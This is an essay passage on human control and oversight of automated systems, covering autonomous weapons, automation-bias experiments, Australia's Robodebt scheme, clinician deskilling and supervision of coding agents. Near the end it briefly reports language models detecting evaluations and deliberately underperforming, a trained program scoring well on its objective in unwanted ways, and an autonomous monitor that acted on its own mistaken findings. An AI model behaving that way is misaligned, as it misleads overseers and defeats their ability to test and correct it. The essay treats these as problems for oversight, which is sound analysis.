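Wood defends what he calls "off-the-loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or recall after launch. He thinks people can control them by setting limits beforehand. He describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration to tell tanks from cars, but cannot tell them from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. A competent user therefore keeps it away from building sites and farmland, or launches it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. She can also restrict its range and program it to switch itself off after an hour. Wood points out that a rule requiring direct human control of every attack would forbid anti-missile systems that armed forces have used for decades.

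Wood thinks the tracking condition sets too high a standard for machines. A thermostat does not detect that a visitor's medical condition makes a cold room dangerous, but its owner still controls it and is at fault if she forgets to turn up the heat. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven could answer that how much a system must respond to depends on what it is used for. They also accept that designers can simplify a system's surroundings, for instance by giving self-driving cars separate lanes. Keeping an anti-tank weapon away from tractors is a similar simplification, so the two positions are closer than Wood suggests.

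Wood worries more about programs that recommend targets for people to approve. Soldiers may defer to these programs, much as Kuflik feared, until they are only pressing buttons. They would then have less control than someone who carefully plans the launch of a weapon she cannot recall.

For Kuflik, Wood's limits would be part of responsible authorisation, but someone would still have to compare what the weapon hit with what the limits should have ruled out. For example, if the weapon destroys three tractors at night, someone needs to find out that the local farmers harvest after dark. Wood also excludes weapons that keep learning in the field, so he does not address Matthias's hardest case.

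Seumas Miller (2025) addresses that case. He argues that control comes in degrees, and that a weapon's ability to learn need not make it unacceptable if it cannot learn during a mission, has a short range and little firepower, and operates where there are no civilians. He holds commanders and politicians responsible for unjust harm if they knew, or should have known, that the weapon was unpredictable. They share this responsibility with others who had the same information, such as designers and operators. Miller thinks institutions can close many responsibility gaps by creating roles with clear duties. Such roles would establish who must answer for the harm, but would not make an officer who had taken care blameworthy.

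Unlike Wood, Miller would prohibit weapons that nobody can override. He finds it hard to see why anyone would design one when they could include an override. Sparrow had already suggested that enemies can jam the communication link and that combat may move too fast for people. Miller discusses a case in which a weapon faces a single attacker, civilians are nearby, and the operator has too little time to make an informed decision. The operator could physically override the weapon but would have no good basis for doing so. Miller calls this a moral dilemma and accepts that using the weapon might be justified. In such a case, the override gives the civilians little more protection than Wood's limits would.

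In Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019), Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former US Navy fighter pilot, proposes replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human certification". She has little faith in decisions made under pressure. In 1994, American F-15 pilots enforcing a no-fly zone over northern Iraq mistook two American helicopters for Iraqi ones and killed all 26 people on board. One investigation attributed the accident to 130 human errors.

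Cummings wants people to certify in advance that a target is legitimate under specified conditions, and that the weapon can identify and engage it better than a human could. In 2019 she thought computer vision based on machine learning fell well short of this standard for moving targets. She thought armed forces would be obliged to use any weapon that did meet the standard. She would also end American weapons makers' legal protection against claims for battlefield accidents, which would give them a reason to test honestly.

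Certification has the advantage of coming before the first strike, and it formalises Kuflik's requirement that people be competent to judge a machine before they delegate to it. But it takes a lot of testing. To be 95 per cent confident that the imaginary weapon makes fewer than one wrongful strike in 200, testers would need about 600 trial strikes without an error, and the result would hold only for conditions like those of the trials. An army that certified the weapon in open desert would have to test it again before using it in a town.

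## Evidence on whether people can review AI systems and withdraw their authority

Kuflik's duty of oversight makes sense only if people can carry it out. He assumed that someone competent to give a machine a task could also notice when the machine did it badly, and would then act. Psychologists, doctors and a public inquiry have since produced evidence on both assumptions, though they were not testing his argument.

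### Noticing a wrong answer

*Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), published the same year as Kuflik's article, compared people doing a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid. According to *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, eighty students steered with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half had an aid that announced events and told them what to do. The experimenters warned this group that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges never were. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

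Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 3 per cent of the same events. The aided students also followed 65 per cent of the wrong instructions, although the correct readings were on the screen. Yet they did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 per cent of events, compared with 84 per cent for the others. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* overstates the problem when it describes the aided students as almost always following wrong instructions. Nearly all of them did so at least once, but on average they did so about four times in six.

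The students underestimated the aid, guessing that it announced about 81 per cent of events when it announced 94 per cent. Those who made the most errors tended to feel that the aid had taken over responsibility for watching the gauges. This is a small-scale version of what Kuflik called abdication.

Professional pilots made similar mistakes in a related trial with displays much like a Boeing 747-400's. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that nearly all of them shut down an engine after a false fire warning. The same pilots said on a questionnaire afterwards that such a warning was not enough to diagnose a fire.

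Skitka tested several remedies for automation bias on another 144 students. Adding a second crew member made no difference, and neither did telling students to verify instructions or printing "Verify" beside each one. Explaining automation bias beforehand reduced the average number of wrong instructions followed from 3.84 out of six to 2.59, but it did not help students notice events that the aid missed. The result for pairs shows a limit of Kuflik's two-person rule for overriding a plane's computer. The rule protects against one pilot's mistaken override, but it does not help if neither pilot looks at the mountain. More encouragingly for Kuflik, a later experiment by the same researchers found that people who had to justify their performance made fewer errors of both kinds, so expecting to answer for the result does seem to make people check.

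These experiments tested whether people would override an aid in individual cases. Most participants were students with nothing at stake and only seconds to respond. Periodic review would have done better, because anyone who compared the two groups' records, as Skitka did, could see which of the aid's failures people were missing.

Controlled trials on real patients can reveal less than simulator studies about whether people catch errors. In the Shanghai insulin trial, for instance, doctors accepted almost every dose the program suggested. They may have checked carefully and found the doses sound, or approved anything that looked ordinary. To find out which, the researchers would have had to slip in wrong doses, which would be unethical on a ward but possible in a simulator.

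### Why Australia kept Robodebt running

Periodic review can fail too, even when the program is far simpler than a learned system. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, ran in various forms from 2015 until late 2019. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) investigated it and made 57 recommendations. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) reprints its report's overview.

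The Department of Human Services had long compared what people on benefits said they earned with what their employers told the tax office. When the figures differed, officers investigated about 20,000 of the most suspicious cases a year. Robodebt largely replaced these officers with a program that asked each person to explain the difference online. If she did not reply, or confirmed her employer's total, the program spread the total evenly over the period her employer had given, often the whole year. It then raised a debt for any fortnight in which she now seemed to have earned too much.

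Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then earned nothing and lived on benefits for the other half. Her total is $13,000, an average of $500 over the year's 26 fortnights. The program would count $500 of unreported income in every fortnight she was on benefits, although the law based benefits on what people actually earned each fortnight.

In 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. That year, Human Services compared averaged debts with debts staff had calculated by hand, and just over 95 per cent differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report* (2023). The proposal put to Cabinet in March 2015 did not mention averaging and said that nothing would change in how Human Services assessed income.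 In the 2015 pilots, only about 40 per cent of people made contact, so Human Services could expect to average the incomes of most of the others.

In September 2016, the department began sending 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, it had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76 per cent of those who had gone through the online system. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the Commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts or notifying people of them. Newspapers were reporting many debts that were plainly wrong, and a staff member had described the problems to a journalist.

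The department was able to stop the program and briefly did so in January 2017, when it paused the online system to fix problems that recipients were having, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026). The system resumed after the Commonwealth Ombudsman, an independent investigator of government agencies, concluded in April that it complied with law and policy. Officials had misled the Ombudsman about the earlier legal advice, but the office also asked the wrong question. The Commonwealth Ombudsman's *AIAL OCI Speech and Paper* calls the debts "accurate decisions, based on the information which is available" to the department. The program had worked correctly from the tax data, but that data could not show what someone had earned in a particular fortnight, which the law required the department to know.

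Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts* shows that the department's managers judged the scheme by how many reviews it completed and how much money it saved. During 2016, they left staff concerns out of their briefings to the minister. Members of an appeals tribunal repeatedly set aside debts on the ground that averaging alone could not prove them. The department corrected each of those cases but continued to average other people's incomes. In Kuflik's terms, the tribunal exercised case-by-case override, but nobody used its decisions for periodic review.

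Outside solicitors told Social Services in August 2018 that averaging was not permissible, but the department never had their advice finalised. The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, after two court challenges and advice from its Solicitor-General. It repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion. In 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that two of the six people the Royal Commission had referred to it had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. One had misled officials preparing the 2015 proposal, and the other had misled the Ombudsman. The Anti-Corruption Commission cleared the other four of corrupt conduct.

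The officials had the competence that Kuflik's duty of review requires. The two departments had lawyers and compliance officers who understood exactly what was wrong, and a layperson can follow the arithmetic. But the officials in charge had promised large savings from the program, so they had a strong reason not to find fault with it. Kuflik says little about reviewers who stand to lose from an honest review. The Commission recommended that the government consider giving a separate body the power to audit automated decisions, and that agencies make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The second recommendation may be more useful, because it would let outsiders check a program without relying on its owners to answer truthfully.

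### Losing the skill to review

Even honest reviewers need to know what good work looks like, and Kuflik warned that people who rely on programs may lose the experience they need to notice when something is wrong. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect in doctors who search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In late 2021, four Polish centres began using AI to help detect these growths. The researchers compared how often doctors found adenomas without the AI before and after its introduction. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 procedures, according to Ynetnews' *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*.

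The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before the AI was introduced (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). HMP Global Learning Network's *AI exposure may reduce polyp detection skills endoscopists* gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points for the drop. The drop remained after the researchers allowed for patients' age and sex.

The result is worrying, but the study was observational. It compared two periods instead of assigning some doctors to use AI and others to work without it, so other changes between the periods, such as in the mix of patients or the pace of work, might explain part of the drop. It's also unclear from the figures whether the doctors lost skill or made less effort, since a doctor who usually has the AI's help may look less carefully on the days she doesn't. The difference matters for Kuflik's warning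 because she could regain her attention much faster than a lost skill.

Programmers may have a related problem. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Nishant Balepur and colleagues of people working with coding agents, AI systems that write and run software. The agents helped people complete an initial task, but these people understood the code less well and lost most of their advantage when they had to extend the program without help. They had not necessarily lost a skill, but they had never learned how this particular program worked, which a reviewer may need to know.

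A hospital can review its AI by comparing detection rates with and without it, rather than relying on any one doctor's judgment. But if the AI and the doctor both miss a growth, the hospital's records will not show it, so someone still has to be able to look again.

### The four steps of review

Kuflik's definition of oversight implies that people must state what they authorised a machine to do, observe what it does, compare the two, and revoke its authority if they do not match. Officials could read Robodebt's rules, but with a learned system some of these steps are harder, even for people who want to carry them out.

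People who authorise a program with written rules can read what it will do, even if the rules are bad. Training provides no such statement. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, points out that designers may give a system an incomplete objective, or that the system may score well on the objective in ways they did not want. For example, a hospital might train a dosing program to maximise the time patients spend in the target blood-sugar range. The program could do this well on average but occasionally cause dangerously low blood sugar in frail patients.

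Nobody writes out a doctor's job as a complete set of rules, and a hospital can likewise authorise a program by its results, for example by setting a maximum rate of low readings as well as a target for time in range. This works when people can say what result they want and check whether they got it, so it works badly for open-ended research, which Tomašev and colleagues give as an example of work that is hard to verify. They also define delegation as transferring responsibility and accountability along with authority. Kuflik could accept that definition for delegation between people, but not the idea that today's machines can take on accountability.

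Kuflik's comparison with a doctor is strongest when applied to observing a system's performance, since a patient can see whether a treatment works without knowing the biochemistry. Ferris and Bonilla describe a woman in much the same position as the patient. She had no formal software training and used coding agents to build and run a platform that handled notes, scheduling and payroll for a healthcare practice. She could not usefully read the code, but she could try each new feature in a private copy before releasing it.

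This worked for what she could see. She depended on automatic checks for the rest, such as backups, and several of those checks misled her. Some monitors confirmed that steps in the backup process had happened, but not that a usable backup existed. One audit stopped running without reporting a failure. Another report calculated its pass rate without counting checks that never ran. For example, if 88 out of 100 checks passed, two failed and ten never ran, the report would show a pass rate of 98 per cent.

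The operator learned to test the checks by deliberately recreating a fault and seeing whether the check caught it. Skitka's team had tested students in much the same way, by planting wrong instructions. Testing checks this way is a good habit for any reviewer, but Ferris and Bonilla studied only one operator and one platform, and they do not claim that her methods reduced the number of defects.

More seriously, a model that recognises a test may behave differently in use. Tomašev and colleagues cite experiments in which language models detected that they were being evaluated, or deliberately performed below their ability.

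People also behave better during an inspection, so a sensible inspector checks ordinary records as well. Periodic review does the same when it relies on what a system did in real use. This works poorly where the first serious failure would be irreversible, as in an air strike, because people then need to trust the tests before they use the system.

Even with a clear standard and accurate records, someone needs time to compare the two. Ferris and Bonilla cite a study in which one developer said that a week's code had grown from a few hundred lines to between 10,000 and 20,000. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the idea of a manager's "span of control" and ask how many AI agents one expert can oversee before fatigue leads to too many errors.

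Other AI agents can do some of the comparing, as they did for the healthcare operator. But her reviewing agents belonged to the same family of models as the agent that wrote the code, so they may have shared its blind spots, as separate teams of human programmers often share theirs. She also had to judge how far to trust the reviewers. Checking a sample of decisions makes the work manageable when errors are common, but a reviewer who reads one decision in a hundred will usually miss a rare error.

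An organisation can usually switch off a program more easily than it can dismiss a doctor. The healthcare operator kept this power by denying her agents access to live data and requiring her approval before any change went into use. She had less protection from one of her own monitors, which had the authority to act on its own findings. It mistook long-running work for a failure and repeatedly tried to repair it, disrupting the practice's operations.

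Switching a system off does not undo what it has done. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want stricter limits on agents that make trades, delete databases or send emails than on agents that only draft them. An organisation that switches a system off also needs another way of doing the work. If the Polish figures reflect a real loss of skill, a hospital that withdrew its AI would rely on doctors who find adenomas in six fewer patients per hundred than they did before the AI was introduced.
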